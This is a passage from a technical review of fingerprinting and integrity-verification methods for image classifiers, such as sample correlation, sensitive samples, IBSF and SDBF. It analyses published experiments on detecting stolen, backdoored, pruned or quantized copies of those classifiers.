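The gap becomes narrow in a larger example. Suppose the owner uses 100 images, ten from each of ten classes, and the source model labels all of them correctly. An unrelated model makes one mistake and puts an image from class 1 into class 2. That separates the image from nine others and groups it with ten new ones, which changes 19 pairs, or 38 of the matrix's 10,000 entries. The distance is 0.0038. An unrelated model with five such mistakes has a distance of about 0.02, and a copy that gained two during fine-tuning has a distance of about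 0.008. Four more such mistakes would make the copy's distance the larger of the two.

The owner needs inputs that competent models can answer differently, so that copies match the source model's outputs more closely than unrelated models do. Li and colleagues use adversarial examples for this. Guan and colleagues avoid them because a copier can remove their effect through adversarial training, and propose two other kinds of input instead.

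### Images that the source model gets wrong

SAC-w uses unaltered images that the source model misclassifies. The owner finds them in her own dataset as follows:

1. She trains several surrogate models by distillation from the source model, which amounts to making copies of her own network.
2. She runs the source model and the surrogates on her labelled images.
3. She keeps the images that the source model and every surrogate get wrong.
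4. If she also has unrelated models trained on the same data, she can narrow the set to images that those models get right.

The surrogates help identify mistakes that copies are likely to share. The source model may mislabel an image through an accident of its training that a copier's new network would not reproduce. If the surrogates also get the image wrong, they may have learned the mistake from the source model's answers. The image may also be blurred or mislabeled in the dataset, in which case unrelated models will usually get it wrong too. Step 4 removes most such images, but Guan and colleagues treat it as optional.

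Step 3 requires the models to misclassify a sample, but their wrong labels can differ. For example, a cat image qualifies if the source model labels it a dog and a surrogate labels it a frog. SAC-w uses the correlation matrix to compare the pattern of answers, whereas the baseline that Godinot and colleagues later introduced checks directly whether the suspect repeats the source model's wrong labels.

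Misclassified images are also scarce. Guan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 source model misclassifies about 13% of new images, and classifiers usually misclassify fewer of the images they were trained on. The surrogates reduce the number further. Guan and colleagues report that SAC-w usually needs thousands of ordinary images to draw from, and that preparing it for CIFAR-10 took about 40 minutes, while their other variant, SAC-m, took less than five seconds.

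### Mixed and compressed images

SAC-m creates hard images instead of searching for them. It uses CutMix, a technique that engineers normally apply to training data, which cuts a patch out of one image and pastes it onto another:

x̃ = M ⊙ x₀ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₁

M is a mask of zeros and ones with the same dimensions as the image, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mixed image takes its pixels from x₀ where the mask is 1 and from x₁ where it is 0. In training, the mixed image gets a mixture of the two labels, but a fingerprint doesn't need a label because the owner records only the models' outputs.

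Guan and colleagues may apply CutMix several times, and on CIFAR-10 they also flip the result. Their formula for the flip is a transpose, which swaps rows and columns and so turns a standing horse on its side. They left out the flip on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, because mixing alone was enough. An image that is part horse and part lorry has no correct class, so competent models classify it differently. The owner needs only 100 or 200 ordinary images to mix and trains no surrogates.

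The third variant, SAC-JC, came from a follow-up paper, *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (Guan, Liang and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested 14 image corruptions from a collection by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, and computed the average AUC of each over several kinds of copy. JPEG compression had the highest average, so SAC-JC compresses randomly chosen ordinary images and uses them as inputs. Compression converts the colours, reduces the resolution, splits the image into patterns of coarser and finer detail, and rounds off the strength of each pattern. People tend not to notice the loss at moderate settings, but a network that relied on the lost detail will change its output.

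Guan and colleagues give two further reasons for using compressed images. People compress photographs every day, so the operator of a suspect service has little reason to think a JPEG is a test, while an adversarial example may set off a detector. Compression is also unrelated to a model's resistance to adversarial examples, so strengthening that resistance helps a copier less. Preparing the images for a fingerprint takes only 0.16 seconds.

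They chose JPEG from 14 candidates because it best separated copies from unrelated models, and they judge the finished method by the same criterion. This calls for some caution, because the best of 14 candidates will usually look somewhat better in the comparison that selected it than it does on new models.

Adding more inputs does not always help either. Godinot and colleagues found that SAC became less accurate when they raised the number of queries from 100 to 400. They suggest that similarities within each model increase with the number of inputs, for both copies and unrelated models, which narrows the gap between them. The formula alone does not explain such an effect, since it averages over all pairs.

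### Systems that answer only yes or no

A face-verification system takes two photographs and outputs whether they show the same person. It doesn't return a class or probabilities, so a single photograph has no output to put into a correlation matrix. Guan and colleagues construct an output for each photograph with a procedure they call Feature from Reference Images.

The owner collects 51 photographs of one person. One is the target, which she compresses as a JPEG, and the other 50 are references. She submits the target with each reference in turn and records 1 for "same person" and 0 for "different people":

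F = [V(target, reference 1), V(target, reference 2), …, V(target, reference 50)]

V is the system's answer. The resulting list of 50 zeros and ones replaces the model's output for that target. She repeats this for other targets, each with its own references, and computes the cosines between the lists as before.

Suppose there are only four references, and the source model gives (1, 1, 0, 1) for one target and (1, 0, 0, 1) for another. The cosine between these vectors is 2/√6, or 0.82. If a suspect accepts all four references for the first target, giving (1, 1, 1, 1), and matches the source on the second, its cosine is 0.71. The two models' matrices then differ by 0.11 in that entry.

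Compression matters because all the correct answers are "yes". On clear photographs, a good verifier would return only ones, and its matrix would look like that of any other good verifier. The compressed target has to be hard enough to cause some mistakes. If compression damages it so much that a system rejects all 50 references, the list contains only zeros, and the cosine is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

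The cosines also have a different meaning here. With class probabilities, the third number in every output refers to the same class, but here the third numbers for two targets come from unrelated reference photographs, so a high cosine does not show that the system treats the two targets as similar. The matrix can still serve as a fingerprint as long as the owner keeps the references in the same order for both models. Without class probabilities, she also needs more queries, since 20 targets already require 1,000 comparisons.

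### Setting the threshold

The owner still has to decide how small a distance counts as evidence of copying. In 2022 Guan and colleagues suggested measuring the distances of some known models and setting the threshold d halfway between two averages, one for unrelated models and one for copies made by extraction with adversarial training. These copies are among the hardest to recognise, so a threshold that catches them should catch most others. Guan and colleagues offered this method as an example and left the best choice of d to future work.

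For the experiments in their 2024 paper, Guan and colleagues switched to a rule from Li and colleagues' *ModelDiff*, which collects reference models not derived from the source and sets the threshold at the highest similarity any of them reaches. SAC measures distance, so its threshold is the smallest distance between the source and any unrelated model. The owner no longer has to make any copies, and Guan and colleagues used only four unrelated models.

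The two rules can classify the same suspect differently. Suppose four unrelated models have distances of 0.24, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.36, which average 0.30, and adversarially extracted copies average 0.12. The midpoint rule sets d to 0.21, and the smallest-distance rule sets it to 0.24. A suspect with a distance of 0.22 is therefore a copy under the smallest-distance rule but not under the midpoint rule.

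On KDEF, a set of photographs of faces showing different emotions, Guan and colleagues computed the smallest-distance threshold for source models with four different architectures. The thresholds ranged from 0.295 to 0.321, and those from one architecture worked well on the others. This is evidence that the threshold is stable within one task, but it does not show that four unrelated models are enough to establish how close an unrelated model can come. If a fifth unrelated model is drawn from the same population, each of the five is equally likely to have the smallest distance, so the new one has a one-in-five chance of falling below the threshold and looking like a copy.

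## Experiments on detecting any change to a model

A customer who uses sensitive samples needs no threshold, because one changed label shows that the provider's network differs from hers. But she needs to know how many inputs to send before she can expect an altered network to change a label. Published figures range from one input to tens of thousands, depending on the network, the alteration and how she makes the inputs.

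### The 2019 tests

He et al. reproduced four attacks from earlier research. In the first, they put a trojan into VGG-Face by retraining selected neurons until the network misidentified every face with the trojan's trigger. In two poisoning attacks, they retrained a seven-layer classifier of German traffic signs (the GTSRB dataset) on harmful examples so that it misread stop signs, in one attack as any other sign and in the other as a 100 km/h speed limit. In the fourth, they compressed a seven-layer CIFAR-10 classifier by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, and retrained it to keep its accuracy.

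For each network, they generated 500 candidate inputs and chose a few with MANC, their rule for covering as many neurons as possible. They counted a change as detected if the altered network's top label differed for at least one chosen input. The missing rates over 10,000 repetitions were as follows:

| Alteration | 1 input | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 8 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
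| Poisoning, any wrong sign | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Poisoning, one fixed wrong sign | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Compression | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.04% |

Compression was the hardest change to detect, since a single input missed it about half the time. Eight independent inputs with that miss rate would all miss it 0.33% of the time. The measured rate is one eighth of that, which suggests that MANC picks inputs that detect changes the others miss.

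The claim of up to 103 times fewer queries comes from a longer run with 100 million repetitions. He and colleagues needed 309 ordinary images but only 3 sensitive samples to reduce the missing rate for the speed-limit attack to one in 100 million. For compression, they needed 502 ordinary images and 31 sensitive samples, a ratio of 16. The ratio also depends on the missing rate the customer accepts. At 1%, she needs 77 ordinary images or 2 sensitive samples for the speed-limit attack, a ratio of about 39.

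He and colleagues describe one altered network for each attack, so the repetitions appear to vary the inputs and not the alteration. A missing rate of one in 100 million then means that almost any set of inputs would expose that particular trojan, but it is weak evidence about other trojans. The trojan was also fairly crude. He and colleagues needed 28 ordinary images to reach a missing rate of one in a thousand, which implies that about 22% of ordinary faces received a new label, if the label changes are independent. An intruder who changed fewer ordinary answers would be harder to catch.

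A customer can detect changes more easily when the service returns more than the top label. With one input, the missing rate for the trojan fell from 5.93% to 0.43% when the service also gave the top label's probability to two decimal places, and to 0.00% when it gave the three most likely labels.

He et al. also tested their method against an intruder who knows the algorithm, generates sensitive samples from the intact network, and fine-tunes the altered network to answer them correctly. This fine-tuning made the alteration easier to detect. With one input, the missing rate fell from 12.26% to 4.82% for the first poisoning attack and from 2.20% to 0.02% for the second. They explain that the extra training moved the network still further from the original, and that the customer's own inputs, which the intruder had not seen, detected the additional change. The experiment does not cover an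 intruder who learns to recognise the test inputs and answers them with a saved copy of the original.

### When an unaltered network can raise an alarm

He et al.'s guarantee of zero false positives holds only if inference is deterministic. Their experiments produced no false positives, but a customer computes her reference answers on her own machine, and the provider may use different hardware and software, which could change the model's answers slightly and cause a false positive.

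Computers round every result to a limited number of digits, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order in which a program adds them. Two runs of the same network on different kinds of graphics card can therefore differ in the last digits. This doesn't change the label of a clear photograph, because the top class leads by a wide margin, but the top two classes for a sensitive sample are often nearly tied. If their logits differ by 0.00001 and the rounding error is 0.00002, the label can change even though the weights haven't. The customer could discard inputs with such a small lead, but she would lose some of her most sensitive ones.

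The provider must also receive exactly the input she tested. If the service resizes or recompresses images, the network receives different pixels. Even saving an image in the usual format rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels, so she has to round the image before recording its label.

A correctly detected change may not be malicious. In *VerIDeep*, He and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell a malicious change from a benign update, and that the customer must make a new fingerprint whenever she updates her network. She would also need a new one if she agreed to let the provider store the weights with less precision. In *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues use inputs designed to distinguish accidental modification from malicious tampering.

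*VerIDeep* also leaves out attacks on the program that runs the network. It checks only the weights, and He et al. expect other tools, such as secure hardware, to protect the execution.

### Inputs placed where the label is about to change

The 2019 objective rewards large changes in the probabilities, but these changes may not alter the top label. Several later methods are designed for label-only access and search directly for inputs near a decision boundary.

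Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *PublicCheck*, wanted any user of a service to be able to check it, including resellers who have never seen the weights. They use an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder turns an image into a compact code and a decoder turns the code back into an image. Starting from the code z of an ordinary image, they search for the smallest change Δz at which the decoded image gets a new label:

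label(decode(z + Δz)) ≠ label(decode(z))

They then draw random changes of about that size, so that some decoded images fall just short of the boundary and others just beyond it. Finally, they discard any image that is too far from ordinary images of its class on a measure of visual similarity. The search needs only the network's outputs, and they report cutting the time to generate inputs from 300 seconds to 1. At that speed, a tester can use each input only once, which prevents a provider from memorising the test.

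Wang and colleagues tested three backdoor attacks, which like trojans make a network respond to a hidden trigger. On CIFAR-10, one input detected 76% of the alterations and two detected 97.9%. They also pruned between 15% and 24% of the weights and retrained, which lowered accuracy by less than 2%. One input detected 57% of the pruned networks on CIFAR-10 and more than 90% on CIFAR-100, and five inputs detected all of them on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, two inputs detected about 98% of the pruned networks, more than the 82% expected if each detected 57% independently, possibly because inputs on opposite sides of a boundary respond to shifts in opposite directions.

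*Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting* (IBSF) looks for points where several classes meet. Bai and colleagues start from an ordinary image, take the K classes that the network rates highest for it, and change the pixels slightly to maximise

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where the sum covers only those K classes. For K of three or more, H is largest when each of them has probability 1/K. For K = 2 the formula behaves a little differently. Each term peaks at a probability of about 0.37, so the best input is still a tie between the two classes, but 26% of the probability goes to the others.

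Bai and colleagues support this objective with a proof that sensitivity rises with the number of tied classes. They measure change by the cross-entropy between the predictions before and after tampering, and assume that the average change in each probability is zero. The formula then reduces to the entropy of the original prediction, which is log K at a K-way tie. However, the cross-entropy of any prediction with itself is also its entropy, so the formula gives log K even if nobody alters the network. The formula therefore measures the uncertainty of the original prediction, and multi-way ties have to be justified by experiments.

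Bai and colleagues made ten altered networks for each of six kinds of tampering on three datasets. Their targeted attack is among the hardest to notice, because it fine-tunes only the last layer to change the label of a single image. On CIFAR-10, one IBSF input detected this attack 35.7% of the time with K = 2 and 65.2% with K = 10. Five inputs with a large enough K detected every altered network, including those pruned by 20%.

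Sensitive samples, the 2019 method, beat IBSF in one comparison, detecting trojans 3.7 percentage points more often on CIFAR-10 with K = 2 and one input. Bai and colleagues attribute this to trojans heavily changing the last layer, whose weights sensitive samples target. At K = 10, IBSF detected trojans more often. IBSF is also much faster because it avoids the second derivatives that sensitive samples require. For a large vision transformer, it took 8.4 seconds per input, compared with 193 seconds for sensitive samples.

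Bai and colleagues object to generating inputs through a service, as PublicCheck allows, because if an intruder has already altered the deployed network, the tester will record the altered network's answers as correct. The owner has the original weights, so they can generate the inputs themselves and give them to a trusted third party.

### Steep boundaries and smoothed networks

SDBF, by Bai and colleagues, combines a tie among several classes with large activations. It minimises

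variance of the top K logits − λ × length of the vector of those logits

The variance term makes the logits equal, so the classes are tied, and the length term makes the logits large, with λ setting the balance. Large logits help if they come from large activations, because the same change to a weight then moves the logits further. They are not useful in themselves, since adding a constant to every logit changes no probability. Bai and colleagues call ties where the logits are this sensitive to weight changes steep decision boundaries, and need only first derivatives to find them.

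On ImageNet, with K = 10 and a single input, SDBF detected 94.7% of quantized networks, 95.4% of pruned networks and 91.4% of networks whose last layer was fine-tuned at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights). With K = 2, it detected only 62.1% of the fine-tuned networks.

Adversarial training smooths boundaries, so it could weaken a method that depends on steep ones. To test this, Bai and colleagues took two large CIFAR-10 classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained, and fine-tuned the last layer as before. At K = 2, the detection rate fell slightly and the search took a little longer, but SDBF remained effective with larger K. Their intuition is that adversarial training smooths the boundary between the true class and one wrong class at a time, so the places where three or more classes meet may be less smooth. They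 leave the details to future work.

### Learning from modified networks and pairing inputs

*Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents MiSentry, which relies on a collection of modified networks and does not try to find a boundary directly. It also keeps the entropy of the original model's prediction within a range typical of ordinary inputs, to make the test harder for the provider to spot. In the ImageNet comparison, one MiSentry input detected 84.9% of last-layer fine-tuning, 92.5% of quantization and 91.3% of pruning, close to IBSF and well ahead of the 2019 method.

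Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, use two almost identical images on opposite sides of a boundary. They call this a watermark, but they leave the source model's weights alone, so it is a fingerprint in the sense used here. The procedure has three stages:

1. The owner uses a secret key to generate an extra layer that turns the network's N class scores into two.
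2. She adjusts an image of random pixels until the two new scores are nearly equal and the activations are large.
3. She moves the image in very small steps until its label changes, and keeps the last image before the change and the first one after it.

If the decision boundary shifts in either direction by more than the tiny gap between the two images in a pair, one of their labels should change. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a single pair detected 100% of changes on CIFAR-10, 97.6% on GTSRB and 99.99% on a set of flower photographs. For backdoors, the rates were 99.6%, 92.6% and 99.2%. To make the comparison with two older methods fair, Gao and colleagues also formed random pairs from those methods' inputs. These pairs detected only 47% to 86% of the backdoors.

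The results were different for 8-bit quantization, which one pair detected 44.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, 79.3% on GTSRB and 49.3% on the flowers. On every dataset, random pairs from at least one older method did better. Gao and colleagues suggest that random pairs benefit from being independent, but this does not fully explain the low rates. The two images in a pair are nearly identical but have different original labels. If quantization moves the boundary, the network should give both images the same label, so one label would change. A pair fails only if the quantized network still gives both images their original labels, and it is surprising that this happened more than half the time on two datasets.

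The results at very low learning rates are puzzling too. At 10⁻¹⁰, one pair still detected 49.7% of changes on CIFAR-10 and 68.3% on the flowers. In the usual 32-bit format, the gap between a weight of 0.01 and the next number a computer can store is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, so rounding would erase many updates at this learning rate. Some networks also keep running averages of their activations. Training updates these averages at any learning rate, which might explain the changed labels. Gao and colleagues do not report a test on an unchanged network, which would have shown how often the pairs give a false alarm.

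Customers may struggle to use the method through an ordinary service. The extra layer needs the scores for all classes, so it does not work when the service returns only labels. For two of the three networks, the final steps were also as small as 10⁻⁶ on a scale from 0 to 1. Rounding an image to 256 levels can change a pixel's value by almost 2,000 times that amount, so the two images may no longer lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

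### The 2026 re-measurement

Most of these figures come from the developers of one method or another. Hoque and colleagues have since tested five of the methods on the same networks. They combined three architectures (ResNet-50, MobileNetV3 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16) with three datasets (CIFAR-100, GTSRB and ImageNet), and made 30 modified models for each of the nine combinations. There were five models for each of six kinds of change:

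- **Last-layer fine-tuning** stopped as soon as one probe image changed label, or after 5,000 steps.
- **Targeted attacks** redirected one image to a wrong class and preserved the other answers.
- **Backdoors** aimed for a 90% success rate and could cost at most three percentage points of accuracy.
- **Bit-flip attacks** changed at most five bits of a network with 8-bit weights.
- **Quantization** reduced the weights to between 8 and 4 bits.
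- **Pruning** removed between 5% and 40% of the weights.

Hoque and colleagues tested each modified model with 500 inputs per method and 500 ordinary images. Their flip rates can be converted into queries. If each input changes label independently with probability p, the customer needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

inputs, rounded up, for a 95% chance of at least one change.

| Inputs | Average flip rate | Queries needed | Flip rate after last-layer fine-tuning | Queries needed |
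|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 49.4% | 5 | 21.4% | 13 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 5 | 15.5% | 18 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 9 | 2.5% | about 120 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 13 | 0.5% | about 600 |
| Sensitive samples (2019) | 13.0% | 22 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 41 | 0.24% | about 1,250 |

On average, the 2019 method needs about half as many queries as ordinary images do, and SDBF needs about an eighth as many. But the results differ greatly between alterations. A customer who sends 22 sensitive samples has a good chance of noticing a backdoor, which changed 30.6% of the labels of sensitive samples, and almost no chance of noticing light fine-tuning of the last layer. The figure of 30,000 queries is very rough, because a rate of 0.01% corresponds to only one to three changed labels among 22,500.

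All five methods detected last-layer fine-tuning less often than pruning or quantization. SDBF's labels changed 66.4% of the time after quantization and 62.0% after pruning, while IBSF's changed 61.0% and 61.4% of the time. After quantization, labels changed more often for ordinary images (21.1%) than for sensitive samples (18.8%).

### Why the 2019 method lost most of its advantage

In 2019 tests, one sensitive sample detected the trojan 94% of the time and compression 51% of the time. In 2026 tests, the average detection rates were 31% for backdoors and 19% for quantization. Nobody has repeated both sets of tests while changing one condition at a time, so the causes of the difference can only be estimated.

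He and colleagues used two seven-layer classifiers and VGG-Face, whereas Hoque and colleagues used deeper architectures and up to 1,000 classes. A fingerprint that targets the last layer's weights may be less sensitive to changes in other layers of such networks, but this cannot explain the result for last-layer fine-tuning.

The alterations differ at least as much. The 2019 trojan changed the labels of roughly 22% of ordinary faces, while the 2026 backdoors changed 6.4% of ordinary labels. For quantization, the earlier study made the smaller change. Judging by how many ordinary images He and colleagues needed to detect it, their compression changed only about 3.6% of ordinary labels. Hoque and colleagues went down to 4 bits, where an ordinary photograph often reveals the change without optimisation.

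The implementation also matters because Hoque and colleagues used adapted code that, by their description, does not maximise the sensitivity in the original derivation. They also report flip rates for single inputs, which don't measure any benefit from MANC choosing inputs that complement one another.

The ImageNet tests by SDBF's developers give some idea of how much the set-up can affect the results. The table compares the share of alterations that a single input detected in those tests with the average flip rates reported by Hoque and colleagues. IBSF and SDBF use K = 10 in the ImageNet columns.

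| Inputs | Fine-tuning, ImageNet 2025 | Fine-tuning, 2026 | Quantization, ImageNet 2025 | Quantization, 2026 | Pruning, ImageNet 2025 | Pruning, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive samples | 35.4% | 0.01% | 81.2% | 18.8% | 72.2% | 9.7% |
| PublicCheck | 42.5% | 2.5% | 88.3% | 51.7% | 79.6% | 40.8% |
| MiSentry | 84.9% | 0.5% | 92.5% | 43.0% | 91.3% | 28.1% |
| IBSF | 88.7% | 15.5% | 91.3% | 61.0% | 93.3% | 61.4% |
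| SDBF | 91.4% | 21.4% | 94.7% | 66.4% | 95.4% | 62.0% |

Every method did worse in 2026, not only sensitive samples. Gentler fine-tuning probably explains much of the drop in the first pair of columns, since Hoque and colleagues stopped fine-tuning as soon as a label changed. MiSentry fell furthest in the ranking, from close behind IBSF to below PublicCheck. Hoque and colleagues had to reimplement MiSentry and SDBF, and they trained MiSentry against 12 modified models per combination. A different set of modified models might have produced better inputs.

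SDBF and IBSF rank highest in both sets of tests for fine-tuning and pruning, and sensitive samples rank last among the five methods for all three alterations. This ranking is better supported than any particular detection rate. On sensitivity alone, a customer choosing a method today would have little reason to prefer sensitive samples, the 2019 method.

### Whether sensitive samples can show copying

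Suppose the plant-disease company sends 20 of the same inputs to its rival's service, and all 20 labels match those from its own model. If unrelated models seldom match on such inputs, this is strong evidence that the rival is running an unmodified copy. It cannot prove that the weights are identical, because a very lightly altered copy could also match.

If some labels differ, the company learns only that the rival's model is not an exact copy of its network. The rival could still have stolen the network and then fine-tuned or pruned it. When Hoque and colleagues tested modified versions of an original network, about half of SDBF's labels changed on average.

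The company could instead count the matches, but then it has to know how often unrelated models match. Suppose the rival's service agrees on 10 of 20 SDBF inputs, which is about what we would expect from a modified copy, based on the 2026 average. If unrelated models agree on 10% of such inputs, and the answers are independent, this result is about 27,000 times as likely from a modified copy as from an unrelated model. If unrelated models agree on 50%, the result is equally likely from either, so it isn't evidence for or against copying.

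No study appears to have measured this rate for sensitive samples across a range of unrelated models. The ImageNet tests by Bai and colleagues offer a partial substitute. When they replaced the network with another architecture, a single SDBF input detected the change 96.1% of the time, so the replacement gave the original's label on 3.9% of SDBF inputs. Networks with a fine-tuned last layer matched the original on 8.6%, quantized ones on 5.3% and pruned ones on 4.6%. With 100 inputs, the company would expect about five matches from a pruned copy and four from the other architecture, too small a difference to support an accusation.

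The 2019 inputs would do better at distinguishing fine-tuned copies from another architecture. In the same tests, the other architecture agreed with the original on 17.4% of them and fine-tuned networks on 64.6%, a difference that 100 inputs would show clearly. But quantized networks agreed on only 18.8%, so those copies would again look like another architecture. A replacement network is also a rough stand-in for the unrelated models a rival might have trained, and a provider could have trained it on the original's answers.

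The inputs that were worse at detecting tampering gave stronger evidence of copying when the copy had been fine-tuned. The company would therefore do better to look for inputs whose answers stay the same when the model is altered. It would still have to test those inputs on unrelated models before accusing anyone of copying.

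## Experiments on recognising modified and re-trained copies

Sample correlation has to recognise a copy after the copier has changed it, so Guan and colleagues tested it on copies made in many different ways. In 2022, they tried images that the source model misclassifies (SAC-w) and images made by mixing others (SAC-m). In 2024, they added JPEG-compressed images (SAC-JC).

### The test set-up

For the 2022 tests, Guan and colleagues split each training set in half, with one half for the owner and the other for the copier. The main source model was a VGG, an older design of image classifier, and it reached 87.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The unrelated models and the extracted copies used four architectures (VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet). The team trained five of each so that no result depended on a single training run. This gave 20 unrelated models and 20 copies for each kind of extraction,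 or 400 pairs for calculating an AUC. On Tiny-ImageNet they used only the first 100 classes, because the source model's accuracy would otherwise have dropped to about 40%.

They compared SAC with IPGuard, conferrable examples and EWE, a watermark that Hengrui Jia and colleagues designed to survive model extraction. EWE "entangles" the marked images with ordinary ones during training, so a network that learns the ordinary task from the source tends to learn the mark too.

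The AUCs on CIFAR-10 were as follows. A dash means that the method cannot be applied.

| Modification | SAC-w | SAC-m | SAC-JC | IPGuard | Conferrable examples | EWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers or only the last | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neuron pruning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Extraction from labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
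| Extraction from probabilities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Adversarial extraction | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Transfer to damaged images, same classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transfer to new classes, all layers or only the last | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – | – |

### Fine-tuned and pruned copies

Every method recognised the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 copies perfectly, so this test gives an owner no reason to prefer one. On Tiny-ImageNet, the two fingerprints and SAC again scored 1.00, but EWE fell to 0.48, no better than guessing, when the copier fine-tuned all the layers.

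The methods differed slightly on pruned copies. IPGuard and SAC both had an AUC of 1.00, while conferrable examples scored 0.95 and EWE 0.87. EWE's score may be too high, because Guan and colleagues list its copies as 20% and 30% pruned, whereas the other methods' copies were 30% and 50% pruned. On Tiny-ImageNet, EWE's AUC for pruned copies was only 0.58.

SAC-w stopped recognising copies once the copier had pruned more than about 60% of the source model. Guan and colleagues reply that nobody could use such a network because its accuracy is far below that of unrelated models. Their figures only partly support this. At 50% pruning, the copy was still 83.3% accurate, higher than the unrelated ResNet (82.1%), DenseNet (81.0%) and MobileNet (77.0%) networks, so their argument holds only if accuracy falls steeply soon after that point. They also treat extracted MobileNets with 77.1% accuracy as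 copies worth catching, so they could consistently dismiss a pruned copy only if its accuracy fell below that level.

They don't say whether they retrained the network after each round of pruning in this test. Someone copying a network probably would, and retraining would also change its outputs, so its distance from the source could increase or decrease.

The 60% figure may also overstate how well SAC-w withstands pruning, since Guan and colleagues compare the pruned copy's distance with the average distance of the unrelated models. If the copy escapes detection when its distance reaches that average, roughly half of the unrelated models are by then closer to the source than the copy is. An owner who sets the threshold at the smallest distance of any unrelated model, as Guan and colleagues did in 2024, would fail to detect the copy at a lower pruning ratio.

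Such replies are easier to judge if researchers decide what counts as a usable copy before running the tests. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* did this, requiring at least 85.55% accuracy from a CIFAR-10 copy. That threshold doesn't carry over directly to a different source model, but one this strict would exclude even the copy that Guan and colleagues pruned by 30%, which had 84.7% accuracy.

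### Networks trained on the source model's answers

SAC outperforms the older fingerprints most clearly at detecting extracted copies. On CIFAR-10, SAC-w and SAC-m both scored 1.00 and IPGuard scored 0.81, whether the copier had received labels or probabilities. Some extracted copies were more accurate than independently trained models. For example, a MobileNet reached 77.0% accuracy when trained independently, 80.9% when trained on the source model's labels, and 83.8% when it also used the source model's probabilities.

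SAC-m did not score perfectly on every dataset. For extraction from labels, it scored 0.95 on both CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. This was still much better than conferrable examples, which scored 0.79 and 0.73 respectively.

Copies are harder to recognise after adversarial extraction, which adds adversarial training to extraction from labels. SAC-m's AUC was between 0.89 and 0.94 in all five tests that Guan and colleagues ran.

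| Source model | IPGuard | Conferrable examples | SAC-m |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

The two older methods score below 0.5 on FashionMNIST, which means that unrelated models usually looked more like the source model than the copies did. Adversarial training makes a copy hard to fool, so it can repeat fewer of the source model's wrong answers than an unrelated model without such training.

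SAC did not win everywhere, though. On Tiny-ImageNet, EWE scored 1.00 for adversarial extraction, ahead of SAC-w at 0.92 and SAC-JC at 0.96.

An AUC of 0.92 also does not determine how many copies an owner could catch. With 20 copies and 20 unrelated models, it means that the unrelated model is closer to the source than the copy in about 32 of the 400 pairs. If two unrelated models are each closer to the source than 16 of the copies, a threshold that flags at most one unrelated model catches only four copies, or 20%. But if the errors come from one unusually close unrelated model and one unusually distant copy, the owner can catch 19 copies, or 95%, under the same limit. Guan and colleagues do not report a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, which would show which case is closer to the truth.

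Adversarial extraction lowered the accuracy of the extracted VGG networks from 86.2% to 83.6% and that of the DenseNets from 83.0% to 79.4%, below the accuracy of unrelated networks of the same design. The attack therefore makes sense mainly for somebody who has plenty of images but no correct labels for them.

### Copies moved to new classes

Only SAC could be tested on copies with new classes, because the other three methods depend on the owner's labels. Guan and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 classifier on the first ten classes of CIFAR-100, and the Tiny-ImageNet classifier on that dataset's other 100 classes. SAC-w and SAC-m scored 1.00 on both, whether all the layers were retrained or just the last.

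These tests were narrower than the extraction tests. The transferred copies and the unrelated models trained for the new task were all VGG networks, so the tests don't show whether an unrelated network with another architecture might come closer to the source. There were only five models of each kind, so the AUC depends on just 25 pairs.

One of the two kinds of copy was also useless. The CIFAR-10 copy with only a new last layer classified 34.0% of the new images correctly, while a network trained independently for the same ten classes reached 72.4%. Guan and colleagues set aside heavily pruned copies as too inaccurate to matter, and they should set aside this one for the same reason. The copy with all layers retrained reached 77.9%, so a thief would have gained something from it, and its result is the one that matters to an owner.

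### Why the label-only version ranked the copies last

Guan and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests under label-only access, replacing the probabilities with smoothed labels. The AUC stayed at 1.0 for fine-tuning, pruning and all three kinds of extraction, and fell to 0.9 for transfer with a new last layer. It was 0.0 for transfer with all layers retrained.

So every unrelated model was closer to the source than every copy. Guan and colleagues explain that retraining all the layers changes the network's internal features much more than retraining only the last one. This can explain why the copies lost their resemblance to the source, but copies that had only lost their resemblance should look like unrelated models and give an AUC of about 0.5. If five copies and five unrelated models were ranked at random, the five copies would all rank furthest from the source only once in 252 tries,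 so something must have pushed them further away than the unrelated models.

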